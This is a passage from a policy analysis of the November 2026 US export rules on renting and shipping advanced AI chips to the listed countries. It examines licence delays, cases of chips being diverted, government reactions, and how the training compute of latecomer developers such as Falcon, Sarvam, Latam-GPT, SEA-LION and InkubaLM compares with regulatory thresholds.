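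Operators of larger data centres will probably check their customers more thoroughly. A data centre with 500 H100s and no links to other sites can't exceed the limit even if every customer is Chinese, so its operator has little reason to trace anyone's shareholders. With 5,000 H100s, the operator has to be sure that companies from arms-embargoed countries are using no more than 759 of them. If every customer rented 64 chips, the operator could leave at most 11 customers unchecked. Checking the largest customers first would save work, but it might not satisfy BIS's demand for robust due diligence.

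Small local data centres could therefore be easier for latecomers to use than large international ones, as long as the centres can get chips. Chip suppliers may still ask questions, though. A seller in California, for example, can't see how an operator in Nairobi will run its business, so it might want a full customer list before shipping.

Governments also have a reason to encourage strict checks. BIS announced that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower standing in the American export-control system. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) also lists placement on the Entity List among the possible penalties BIS would apply to the people and companies involved. A country with one or two data centres would have much to lose from a single careless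 operator, so its government might prefer that operators refuse doubtful customers.

The due diligence requirement applies to data centres with advanced chips, whereas the 2024 proposal also covered small server accounts, so a Kenyan shop that rents ordinary web hosting does not have to prove anything. A developer that trains models, however, can face more detailed questions about its ownership than under the 2024 proposal, and from providers all over the world instead of only American ones. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) argued that information about a data centre's customers and their owners may become as important for compliance as the destination of the chips.

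### The government's case

BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of its existing controls on sales to Chinese companies. Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act similarly argued for treating buying and renting alike. BIS argues that companies could use rented chips to train or run models that help develop weapons, steal algorithms or support cyberattacks and disinformation. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule as closing a loophole (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

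The large rentals by Chinese companies support the argument for consistency but are weaker evidence of military use. INF Tech's work, for instance, is commercial. BIS also did not estimate how much computing power Chinese companies had rented, so it will be hard to judge later how much the rule has reduced that amount.

For latecomers, the best argument for the rule is its size limit and list of countries, which let it restrict a company with tens of thousands of chips while leaving the Nairobi start-up free to rent without a licence. In return, the start-up has to go through ownership checks.

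### Objections to the rule

The most immediate complaint is how quickly the rule arrived. BIS used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue the rule without first asking for comments. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect and four weeks before existing operators need their licences. Morrison Foerster advised companies to consider commenting on the 12 million limit and on how to add up linked sites. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan that this was the first BIS rule they had seen that BIS did not write itself.

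Foreign governments have been fairly restrained. A few days before the rule came out, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning warned that American export controls disrupt global supply chains. Two Singaporean ministries said they were consulting affected companies about the impact on business and did not condone using ties to Singapore to evade other countries' laws, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026).

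The most serious legal dispute is over the legal status of earlier data centres that gave companies from the listed countries remote access. Morrison Foerster reported that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" on this question. Wiley and Freshfields both read BIS's earlier advice as having allowed such access.

In the rule's introduction, BIS wrote that exporting advanced chips "for" companies based in the listed countries already required a licence. If "for" covers only chips that the company itself receives, the earlier rentals were lawful. If it also covers chips that somebody else buys to rent to the company, some of the original sales could have been illegal, even though the sellers were following what they understood to be BIS's advice.

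Data-centre operators may have to decide before February how to handle their existing contracts with Chinese customers. An operator that applies for a licence has to tell BIS about those customers, and the government could use that information as evidence if it later treats the old contracts as violations. Ending the contracts quietly avoids the application but loses the income. Either choice could be expensive for a company like Datasection, which has thousands of chips and one dominant tenant.

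## The November 2026 rule on chips for data centres in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil

The second half of the November 2026 rule applies based on where chips are going, regardless of who will use them. Since 19 November, companies have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Singapore is rich, but the World Bank classified the other four as upper-middle-income in July 2025. Those four countries have about 600 million people in total.

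A start-up in Kuala Lumpur does not need a licence to rent 64 H100s, but its Malaysian provider may have to wait for one before installing new chips. An American-owned data centre nearby can install them straight away.

### Which shipments need a licence

Morrison Foerster noted that the requirement covers chips that move within the five countries as well as chips that arrive from abroad. A company in Surabaya therefore needs a licence to sell its used H100s to a data centre in Jakarta. Chips that stay in the same racks under the same owner don't need a licence, so the Kuala Lumpur start-up can keep renting the chips its provider already had.

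BIS mentions no minimum order in its summary of the rule, so a university in Bandung that wants a single server with eight H100s would apparently need a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let the same university buy about 1,700 H100s a year without one.

Companies based in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if certain reports are filed. Stan reported that these are monthly, and according to Morrison Foerster, whoever sends or transfers the chips must file them. The exemption depends on who receives the chips, so an American cloud company can use it for a data centre in Johor and then rent the chips to Malaysians.

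The table applies both halves of the rule to 1,000 H100s in Johor, the Malaysian state with the most data centres.

| Case | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| New chips for a Malaysian cloud company | Yes |
| New chips for a Japanese cloud company | Yes |
| New chips for an American cloud company | No, if the reports are filed |
| New chips for an American cloud company that will rent 800 of them to a Chinese firm | Yes, because of the remote-access limit |
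| Chips that a Malaysian company installed in 2025 and rents to Malaysians | No |

The Japanese company is worse off than it would have been under the AI Diffusion Rule, which favoured companies from allied countries. A Malaysian provider probably couldn't qualify for the new exemption by registering a parent company in Delaware, because its managers would still be in Kuala Lumpur.

The rule also makes it harder for companies in these countries to avoid the licence by designing their own chips, because it gives foreign chip factories fewer ways to show that such designs fall outside the controls. A Brazilian company that has its own AI chip made in Taiwan, for example, could face more questions from the factory.

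### Why these five countries

BIS chose the five countries because it thinks they have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Diversion means chips end up with someone other than the declared buyer, for example when servers sold to a company in Malaysia are later found in Shenzhen.

The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. Johnson cited reports that a former Megaspeed executive helped broker $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed denies breaking American rules. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reported that BIS announced its own rule four days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over his relationship with the former Megaspeed executive. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reported that the US put Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore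 and Thailand on a trade blacklist on 24 November.

Sales figures are weaker evidence. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's chip revenue but used only 1 per cent of the chips, according to 2025 statistics cited in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to their final destination without entering the country. Multinational companies often buy through a Singapore office. Billing records are therefore a poor guide to where chips are, and the gap does not show that anybody smuggled them.

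The list also only loosely matches the known rentals to Chinese companies. INF Tech rented in Indonesia and ByteDance planned to rent in Malaysia, but Tencent's cluster, which is much larger than INF Tech's, is in Japan, which is not on the list. Those rentals were lawful in any case, and the first half of the rule now deals with them. The reason for including Brazil is less obvious, but it may be the large data centre that TikTok plans in the state of Ceará.

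The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS's summary gives no criteria for adding a country. If Kenya became a popular place to rent chips and BIS began to suspect smuggling there, the Nairobi start-up's local provider could become subject to the same rule as a provider in Kuala Lumpur.

### How long a licence might take

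BIS reviews licence applications for the five countries case by case, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). The rule has been in force for little more than two weeks, so earlier licences are the best guide to how long applicants will wait.

In the 2023 fiscal year, BIS took a little over a month on average to decide on an export licence of any kind. The wait then seems to have grown. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications had stalled, and that one official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, described an August 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council in which many American companies complained of long delays. The survey suggests that the delays of 2025 had not gone away, although the council's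 members want faster approvals and officials have more reason to hesitate over sales to China than over sales to Thailand.

The 90-day limit on American agencies offers less protection than it seems to, because time spent checking a buyer abroad or waiting for assurances from the buyer's government doesn't count towards it. Both delays are likely when officials are worried about diversion.

Approval for large chip sales to the Gulf took about six months. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States announced AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which already needed licences for advanced chips. On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and G42, its counterpart in Abu Dhabi, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or roughly 80,000 H100s if each GB300 counts as 2.3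 H100s. Microsoft had received licences for its own data centres in the UAE in September.

The Gulf cases are an imperfect guide, because the application dates are not public and Saudi Arabia and the UAE were also negotiating over investment in the United States. Those talks may have slowed the licences, but they also gave the two countries bargaining power that a data centre in Surabaya doesn't have.

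The next table shows how much revenue a provider could lose while waiting for 1,000 H100s it has ordered, if it would otherwise have rented them all out at $3 an hour each.

| Wait | Comparable case | Rent postponed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Slightly less than BIS's average in 2023 | $2.2 million |
| 90 days | Normal limit for American agencies | $6.5 million |
| 6 months | Gulf approvals in 2025 | $13.1 million |

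The provider doesn't lose all of this money, since it can still rent out the chips after they arrive and may not have to pay for them until then. But it has to pay for its building and staff in the meantime, and older chips rent for less once newer ones are available. Nvidia releases a new generation roughly every year, so a provider that waited six months for each one would spend half its time a generation behind its American competitor.

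BIS licences normally last four years and can cover several deliveries, so an established provider might have to wait through a long review only once, though a new provider would have to do so before earning any rent.

### Whether local developers will move to American clouds

Garekar expected the rule to create a "two-tier operating environment" in Singapore, with strict licensing for local and other non-American operators and exemptions for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If that happens across the five countries, developers who would have rented from a local company may rent from an American one instead.

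The Kuala Lumpur start-up needs 64 H100s for 30 days. Suppose a Malaysian provider charges $3 per chip-hour but has no free chips until its licence arrives, while an American cloud charges $4 and can start tomorrow. The start-up would pay about $184,000 on the American cloud, compared with $138,000 on the Malaysian one. If its engineers cost $16,000 a month and can't do much without the chips, waiting becomes more expensive than switching after about three months. The start-up would probably wait 30 days for the licence, but not six months.

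A developer that switches to a large American cloud can usually still keep its data in the country, because these clouds have data centres in all five countries. However, American law lets investigators demand data that American companies hold abroad, so an American cloud might not be a substitute for a ministry that wants its health records on machines outside American control. A developer that switches may also lose local support and the option of paying in local currency.

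The argument is weaker for ordinary training runs. A training run can take place almost anywhere, because a fraction of a second's extra delay in sending data to the chips matters little. The start-up could rent from a Japanese company in Tokyo, whose new chips need no licence under this half of the rule. The Malaysian provider would lose the business, but an American one would not necessarily gain it.

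Chinese clouds are another alternative. Alibaba and Huawei both operate in Southeast Asia, and the US doesn't license chips designed and made entirely in China as it does Nvidia's. But BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules, because it presumed they were made with American technology. A start-up that moved to a Chinese cloud to avoid a delay could be taking on a larger legal risk.

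Defenders of the rule can reply that it does not cut off supply. Existing chips stay where they are, American companies can keep building, and local companies can still get licences. The limits on Chinese customers may also free some chips for local ones. The Megaspeed case suggests that diversion is a real danger, so a market without licences would have drawbacks too. If smuggling continued, the US government might respond more harshly, for example by capping how many chips each country can buy.

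This reply is fairly convincing about the total amount of computing power, but it doesn't explain why ownership should decide who waits. American companies have more to lose from breaking American law and are easier to investigate, which is some reason to trust them. But Singapore's investigation into false declarations about servers also involves an American supplier, Super Micro. And a Malaysian data centre that serves only local hospitals has little obvious connection with smuggling. BIS could have exempted small orders, or secure operators of any nationality, as the AI Diffusion Rule did.

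Helping American cloud providers would also fit US policy. An executive order of July 2025 set a goal of exporting packages of American AI technology, from chips to finished models. BIS does not give this goal as a reason for the exemption, and the licence could work against it. Garekar saw a possible conflict between the licence and US technology diplomacy in Southeast Asia, since a Malaysian company that can't rely on Nvidia deliveries has more reason to look at Chinese suppliers.

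### Malaysia's permit for American chips

Malaysia had already introduced its own rules against diversion. On 14 July 2025, its trade ministry began requiring a permit to export American AI chips from Malaysia or ship them through the country. Companies had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if they knew or reasonably suspected that an item not on Malaysia's control list would be misused.

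Malaysia's permit covers chips leaving the country. A Malaysian data centre that imports 1,000 H100s and keeps them doesn't need one, and neither does a Chinese company that rents them. The permit therefore put no burden on the Kuala Lumpur start-up, but the American licence can delay the chips it hopes to rent. A Malaysian company that wants to sell its old chips to a buyer in Thailand now needs permission from both the Malaysian and American governments.

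Sixteen months later, Malaysia was on the American list despite the permit. The permit's value depends on inspections, because smugglers don't apply for permits. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 18 November that Malaysia had received no evidence of data-centre tenants re-exporting chips in violation of US rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He wanted to see shipping documents before accusing anyone. The lack of evidence may mean that there was little diversion, or that Malaysian officials had been unable to detect it.

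### Reactions from governments

Johari told data-centre operators to comply with the American rule. He also asked Washington to clarify how the licences would work and what the rule meant for data centres that serve third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government would inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once it had the official requirements. Johari expected more thorough identity checks for companies with customers from outside the United States, which, taken literally, includes Malaysian data centres with Malaysian customers.

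Singapore offered to help American officials check how companies there use their chips, as it had in June 2025, when BIS inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed. Wong said his government does not enforce other countries' export controls but would act against companies that used Singapore to evade them. He thought the effect on chips passing through Singapore was manageable and was more concerned about the chips that Singapore's own companies use.

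Singapore also wants easier access for those companies. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, met the head of BIS on 17 November, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology. If this leads to a faster route for approved companies, Singaporean developers could be among the first to avoid the delay. *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reported that Teo was encouraged that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still setting up activities in Singapore. As American-owned companies, they would qualify for the exemption if they wanted chips there.

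Indonesia has responded similarly. Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026) reported on 27 November that the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, had prepared a response. Four days later, the United States said it was ready to set up secure AI export cooperation with Indonesia (Antara News, *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia*, 2026). Separate deals could shorten the wait, but each government would have to negotiate its own, and a country with little to offer Washington might get worse terms.

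### Investors and data-centre companies

Malaysia has the most money at stake. Mustaffa reported that the government approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, 35.2 per cent of all the investment it approved in that period.

Shares in MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, two engineering companies that help to build data centres, each fell by more than 19 per cent during trading on 17 November, the day after BIS announced the rule, according to EconoTimes, which cited The Edge Malaysia. The falls suggest that investors expected less construction, but the figures are the day's lows, not closing prices, and they don't show how much computing power local developers will lose.

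Lenders had become cautious before the rule came out. On 13 November, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) cited bankers who said that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled. The licence can't be the only cause, although banks may have expected it.

Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Malaysia, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not fled. He thought projects would struggle to find funding if they depended heavily on Chinese customers or had no clear way to comply with American rules. An anonymous former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project expected that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built.

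That would be a smaller loss for local developers than it sounds. The same source said operators had reserved electricity well ahead of demand, half of it for Chinese clients. A data hall that ByteDance would have filled for ten years would not have helped the Kuala Lumpur start-up much. The greater danger is that a bank also turns down a small local provider because it can't tell when, or whether, the provider's chips will arrive.

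A local provider that intends to follow the rules could still have trouble if an earlier tenant attracts attention. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cited a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, which is now on the US blacklist, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor. YTL is a Malaysian conglomerate that also rents out AI computing power and develops a Malay language model. If BIS took longer to review YTL's next order because of Speedmatrix, the delay would also affect Malaysian developers.

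### The threat against countries that tolerate evasion

BIS has threatened to penalize countries that tolerate evasion, with measures such as import restrictions, and to impose temporary export bans on the companies involved. BIS doesn't define "tolerate" in its summary of the rule. A government might know about smuggling and ignore it, or it might have too few customs officers to find eight-chip servers among millions of containers. The second problem is more common in poorer countries. Import restrictions could also hurt people who have nothing to do with AI, such as workers in a Malaysian factory that makes car parts for American customers.

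A few days before the American rule came out, AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported that Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of powerful chips. Depending on its wording, such a law could add Malaysian identity checks to the American ones.

After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and the six related companies, Malaysia told data-centre operators not to host them, rent them space or provide them services. A local developer that rented chips from one of the seven could therefore lose its provider, even if the developer had no part in the alleged diversion.

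## What latecomer developers train, set against the thresholds

In December 2022, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, began training its Falcon language models on chips it rented from Amazon. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) reports that the training run for the biggest model, Falcon 180B, was the largest openly documented at the time. It used about 4% of the 10²⁶ operations at which the 2024 US proposal would have required Amazon to file a report. Most latecomer developers train much smaller models, and many start from one that an American or Chinese company has already trained.

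### Estimating compute from a model's size

Developers seldom publish the number of operations in a training run, but they often publish the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The rule of thumb used earlier estimates the operations as six times parameters times tokens. For each token, computing the model's prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more, which makes six.

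TII trained Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters, on 3.5 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Almazrouei and colleagues reported 43,500 petaFLOP-days. One petaFLOP-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, so their figure is also 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. They may have used the same formula, in which case the match confirms only the arithmetic. At the working speed and price assumed earlier, the run would take 2.6 million H100-hours and cost about $7.9 million.

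The formula should count only the active parameters in "mixture-of-experts" models, which use some of their parameters for each token. Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru, trained such a model on 12 trillion tokens, according to its *Sarvam-105B*. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) reports that the model has 106 billion parameters, of which only about 10 billion are active for each token. Counting the active parameters gives about 7 × 10²³ operations. A regulator who counted all 106 billion would get a figure more than ten times as high and wrongly rank the model above Falcon 180B.

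The formula also leaves out experiments, failed runs and most of the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Even if the total were four times the final run, the top of Egan and Heim's range, Falcon 180B would have taken only 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

### Five models and the chips behind them

The table compares five models by the compute that the latecomer itself used. The income groups are the World Bank's from July 2025.

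| Model | Country and income group | Whose chips | Training operations | Times below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | United Arab Emirates, high | Amazon's cloud | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 26 |
| Sarvam-105B | India, lower-middle | Indian data centres, through a government programme | 7 × 10²³ | 140 |
| Latam-GPT | Chile, high | Amazon's cloud | 1.3 × 10²³ | 800 |
| SEA-LION v4 (Gemma version) | Singapore, high | Amazon's cloud for the earliest SEA-LION models | 8 × 10²² | 1,200 |
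| InkubaLM | South Africa, upper-middle | Apparently Microsoft's cloud, with donated credits | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 17 million |

SEA-LION, short for Southeast Asian Languages in One Network, comes from the national programme AI Singapore. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists the National University of Singapore and Nanyang Technological University as author affiliations. AI Singapore trained its first models from scratch but now mostly adapts open models. For one version of SEA-LION v4, it continued training Google's Gemma on about 500 billion tokens from 11 languages, according to *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on building a Southeast Asian model cheaply. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, that takes about 8 × 10²² operations, almost the same as the $175,000 run described earlier. The Nairobi start-up could complete this training on 64 H100s in about 37 days.

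Google's original training of Gemma took about 28 times as much computation as AI Singapore's addition. *OpenSeal* mentions two other notable families of Southeast Asian models, Sailor 2 and SeaLLM 3, which also build on open models. Building on such models keeps latecomers well below the thresholds, but it also makes them depend on large companies continuing to publish models.

Adapting an open model can work well. In September 2026, AI Singapore adapted two from Nvidia, and the larger one's score on a test of Southeast Asian languages rose from 49.3 to 63.4, according to AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026). That model uses about 12 billion parameters for each token, so training it on even a trillion more tokens would take only about 7 × 10²² operations.

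Latam-GPT, which Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) released in February 2026, builds on Meta's Llama 3.1. IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* (2026) gave its size as 70 billion parameters, while Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* gave around 50 billion. AlgeriaTech's *A Continent Builds Its Own AI* put the training text at more than 300 billion tokens. These figures imply between 0.9 and 1.3 × 10²³ training operations, which would cost at most about $260,000 at the assumed price. That is plausible for a project with a $550,000 budget.

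A check on foreign cloud customers would have been little obstacle to CENIA, because Amazon's cloud division helped present the finished model. CENIA also plans to stop renting. IntelliNews reported that later versions would run on a $4.5 million supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile. At the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier, $4.5 million would buy at most 150 H100s, enough to repeat the first training run in about three and a half weeks. No cloud provider would need to identify CENIA once it stopped renting, and Chile is not among the five countries to which the November 2026 rule extended chip licences.

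Sarvam AI built its previous model from one by the French company Mistral, but it trained Sarvam-105B from scratch. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* says the company did all the training in India on compute from the government's IndiaAI Mission. The 2024 proposal would not normally have covered such a rental, but India's own record-keeping rule would.

Lelapa AI, a company in Johannesburg, trained InkubaLM from scratch on five African languages, including Swahili and Hausa. The model has only 0.4 billion parameters, and its training text came to about 2.4 billion tokens once English and French were added. A single pass through that text would take one H100 about four hours. In tests for *Lugha-Llama* (2025), a paper on adapting models to African languages, InkubaLM averaged 32.9 per cent across 16 African languages on a task with three possible answers, where guessing would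 score about 33 per cent. A government seems unlikely to gain much from checking who trained it, but the 2024 proposal would have required a check if Lelapa AI had rented from an American provider.

### How far the thresholds would have to fall

None of the five models reaches the GPT-4 level of compute at which Egan and Heim wanted checks to start. Falcon 180B comes closest, at about a fifth of that level. Including the compute used to train the original models makes little difference. Meta used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so Latam-GPT's total would still be only about a sixteenth of 10²⁶ operations.

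A threshold of 10²³ operations would cover Falcon 180B, Sarvam-105B and probably Latam-GPT. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, counted at least 324 models that were probably above that level in May 2025. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) puts the cost of reaching the threshold at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which a university could raise.

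A limit on the stock of chips gives a different result for Falcon 180B. The 4,096 chips were A100s, the generation before the H100, with a TPP of about 5,000 each and about 20 million in total, well above the 12 million in the November 2026 rule. TII would not need a licence to rent them today, because the Emirates are not under an American arms embargo. If a Chinese company rented the same cluster in Malaysia, its provider would need a licence, even though the model would be far too small to require a report under the 2024 proposal.

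### Which countries have passed 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations

Epoch AI identified 33 models that developers had probably trained with at least 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025. If Google DeepMind counts as American because of its parent company, all but three came from the United States or China. The exceptions were Mistral Large and Mistral Large 2, from France, and Metabrain, from the Saudi oil company Aramco. China was the only developing country with a model on the list.

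The evidence for these three is weak. Epoch AI rated the estimates as low-precision, and put Metabrain and the first Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10²⁵, barely above the threshold. It also found 22 models that were probably below 10²⁵ but might not be. When it tested its method of estimating compute from a model's test scores, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Only two of the 33 models had estimates above 10²⁶, and both were American. Epoch AI put xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and made a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Other models have probably passed 10²⁶ since then, but training compute still seems to be concentrated in a few countries. In a chart by the commentator Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's data up to August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train leading models.

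Smaller training runs are somewhat more widely spread among countries. Over half of the models trained with more than 10²³ operations came from the United States and a quarter from China, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The European Union had 45 such models and Britain 41. These figures are based on where the developers were, which may be far from the chips they used. Falcon 180B counts as Emirati even though TII trained it on an American company's machines.

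Epoch AI's 2025 projection assumed that the largest training runs would keep growing by a factor of 4.6 a year. The next table shows how long each developer would need to reach 10²⁶ if its own training runs grew that fast.

| Starting point | Growth needed | Years at 4.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 (2024) | 5 times | 1.0 |
| Metabrain (2024) | 9 times | 1.4 |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 26 times | 2.1 |
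| Sarvam-105B (2026) | 140 times | 3.2 |
| Latam-GPT (2026) | 800 times | 4.4 |

On this assumption, Sarvam AI would get there in 2029 and CENIA in 2030. Those dates are probably too early, since few public budgets can grow at that rate. TII would have passed 10²⁶ in late 2025, but it turned to smaller models. India's Press Information Bureau put the government's financial and compute support for Sarvam AI at 246.72 crore rupees, or roughly $28 million. If Sarvam AI had spent all of it renting H100s to train one model, it could have reached about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

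Some latecomer countries will soon have enough chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, though they may not use them for one. The chips that the United States approved for G42 in Abu Dhabi in November 2025 could perform that many operations in about five weeks, and so could those it approved for Humain in Saudi Arabia. In India, the 32,000 H100s that Yotta planned to order would need about three months. A threshold fixed in operations also gets cheaper to reach as the price of computation falls. If that price fell by 30 per cent each year, a run of 10²⁶ operations that costs $208 million now would cost about $71 million in three years.

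Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its 2030 projections ranged from 61 to 528, depending mainly on how much companies invest. Epoch AI did not break these figures down by country, but 200 such models probably would not all come from the United States and China. A reporting rule that once covered only the largest developers in those two countries could therefore start to cover a few latecomers.

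### Where developers can rent chips

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), by Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins of the Oxford Internet Institute, examines where the large public clouds offer GPUs. It divides countries into a "Compute North", which has the chips best suited to training, a "Compute South", which has mostly older chips better suited to running finished models, and "compute deserts", which have neither. The same researchers repeated the exercise in 2025 and found AI data centres in only a little over 30 countries. American and Chinese companies operated more than 90 per cent of the centres, and almost none were in Africa or South America.

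These counts give a country with a few hundred GPUs the same weight as one with a hundred thousand. They also cover only the large public clouds, so they leave out chips owned by local companies, such as Yotta's in India.

Being in a compute desert also hinders training less than the term suggests. CENIA's project processed about 8 terabytes of data. Sending that much to another continent at 100 megabits per second takes about a week, a small part of a project lasting many months. Distance matters more for a finished model that has to answer users quickly.

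A developer in Nairobi does lose the option of using a provider under Kenyan law. The developer depends on foreign companies, and therefore on the rules of the countries where those companies and their chips are.

### Obstacles that exist without any identity rule

Price is the first constraint on latecomer developers. Renting 64 H100s for 30 days costs about $138,000, which is more than 60 times Kenya's annual economic output per person but less than twice the US figure. Even if the hourly price is the same in both countries, investors and universities in Kenya have far less money to spend.

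Exchange rates add a risk that American developers don't face. Cloud companies usually set GPU prices in dollars. During 2023, the price of a dollar in Kenyan shillings rose by more than a quarter. A start-up that had raised just enough shillings in January to rent 64 chips for a month could have afforded only about 50 in December.

Paying can be difficult even for a customer who has the money. In 2022, several Nigerian banks limited foreign spending on ordinary naira cards to $20 a month, which would pay for fewer than seven H100-hours. A company can pay by bank transfer instead, but it may have to wait for its bank to find dollars, and a provider may offer invoices only to established customers.

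Large clouds also limit how many GPUs a new customer can use, partly because criminals open accounts with stolen cards to mine cryptocurrency. Amazon sets its limits in virtual processors. A new account's limit for the fastest GPU machines is often zero, and running eight of them, with 64 H100s in total, requires a limit of 1,536. The customer has to request an increase and may have to explain what it is for. When chips are scarce, a provider has good reason to favour customers with a long payment history.

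A developer that rents 64 H100s has usually already answered questions about its identity and plans. A legal identity check would add questions about its owners and require some documents, but much of the delay could happen without it. The check would change more for a student who now needs only an email address and a card to rent one GPU. Donated credits can cover the price, as they apparently did for InkubaLM, but the recipient still needs an account and may have to pass the check.

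### Four renters under each rule

Four hypothetical customers show how the rules differ. A start-up in Nairobi and a company in Kinshasa, Democratic Republic of the Congo, each want 64 H100s for a project the size of SEA-LION v4. A laboratory in São Paulo and a firm in Jakarta with a Chinese parent each want 1,000 H100s to train a model that needs as much compute as Falcon 180B, which would take about 109 days.

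In the table, "none" means the rule itself adds no burden. Each customer rents abroad from an American cloud company unless the row describes another arrangement.

| Rule | Nairobi start-up | São Paulo laboratory | Jakarta firm with Chinese parent | Kinshasa company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal: identity check | Screening | Screening | Screening | Screening |
| 2024 proposal: report on training run | None | None | None | None |
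| 2024 proposal: ban on the customer's country, if ordered | Denial | Denial | Denial | Denial |
| Egan and Heim's scheme | None | None for this run | None for this run | None |
| California's SB 1047 | None | None | None | None |
| India's rule, if renting in India | Screening | Screening | Screening | Screening |
| AI Diffusion Rule | None | None | None | None |
| Remote Access Security Act, House text, if BIS used it fully | Delay or denial | Delay or denial | Delay or denial | Delay or denial |
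| Remote Access Security Act, Senate text, if BIS used it fully | Screening | Screening | Unclear, possibly delay or denial | Screening |
| November 2026 rule: remote access | Screening | Screening | Delay, possibly denial | Screening, possibly refusal by the provider |
| November 2026 rule: new chips for a local provider in five countries | None | Delay | Delay | None |

Only India's rule and the two parts of the November 2026 rule are in force. The AI Diffusion Rule row covers only renting, not the rule's limits on local providers.

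The Nairobi start-up needs no licence under the current American rule, but it should finish its ownership check before it reserves the chips. Once the reservation begins, each week without access wastes about $32,000 in rent. However, a provider with a long queue may not hold a place for the start-up during the check.

Whether the São Paulo laboratory faces a delay depends on its provider. Its 1,000 H100s total 15.8 million TPP, but the 12 million limit doesn't apply to a Brazilian customer. A Brazilian provider that has to buy the chips needs a licence, while an American cloud company in São Paulo doesn't need one if the reports are filed. If the American company charged $4 per chip-hour instead of $3, the project would cost $2.6 million more. If the laboratory's staff cost $200,000 a month, waiting for the licence would be cheaper unless it took more than 13 months. The laboratory could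 avoid both the wait and the higher price by renting in Chile or the United States, provided that its data could leave Brazil.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers compute that a data centre provides "to or for" companies from the listed countries. If the laboratory trained the model under contract for a company in Shenzhen, the provider might need a licence even though its customer was Brazilian. Publishing a paper with Chinese academics would be much less likely to require one, but a cautious provider might still ask about it.

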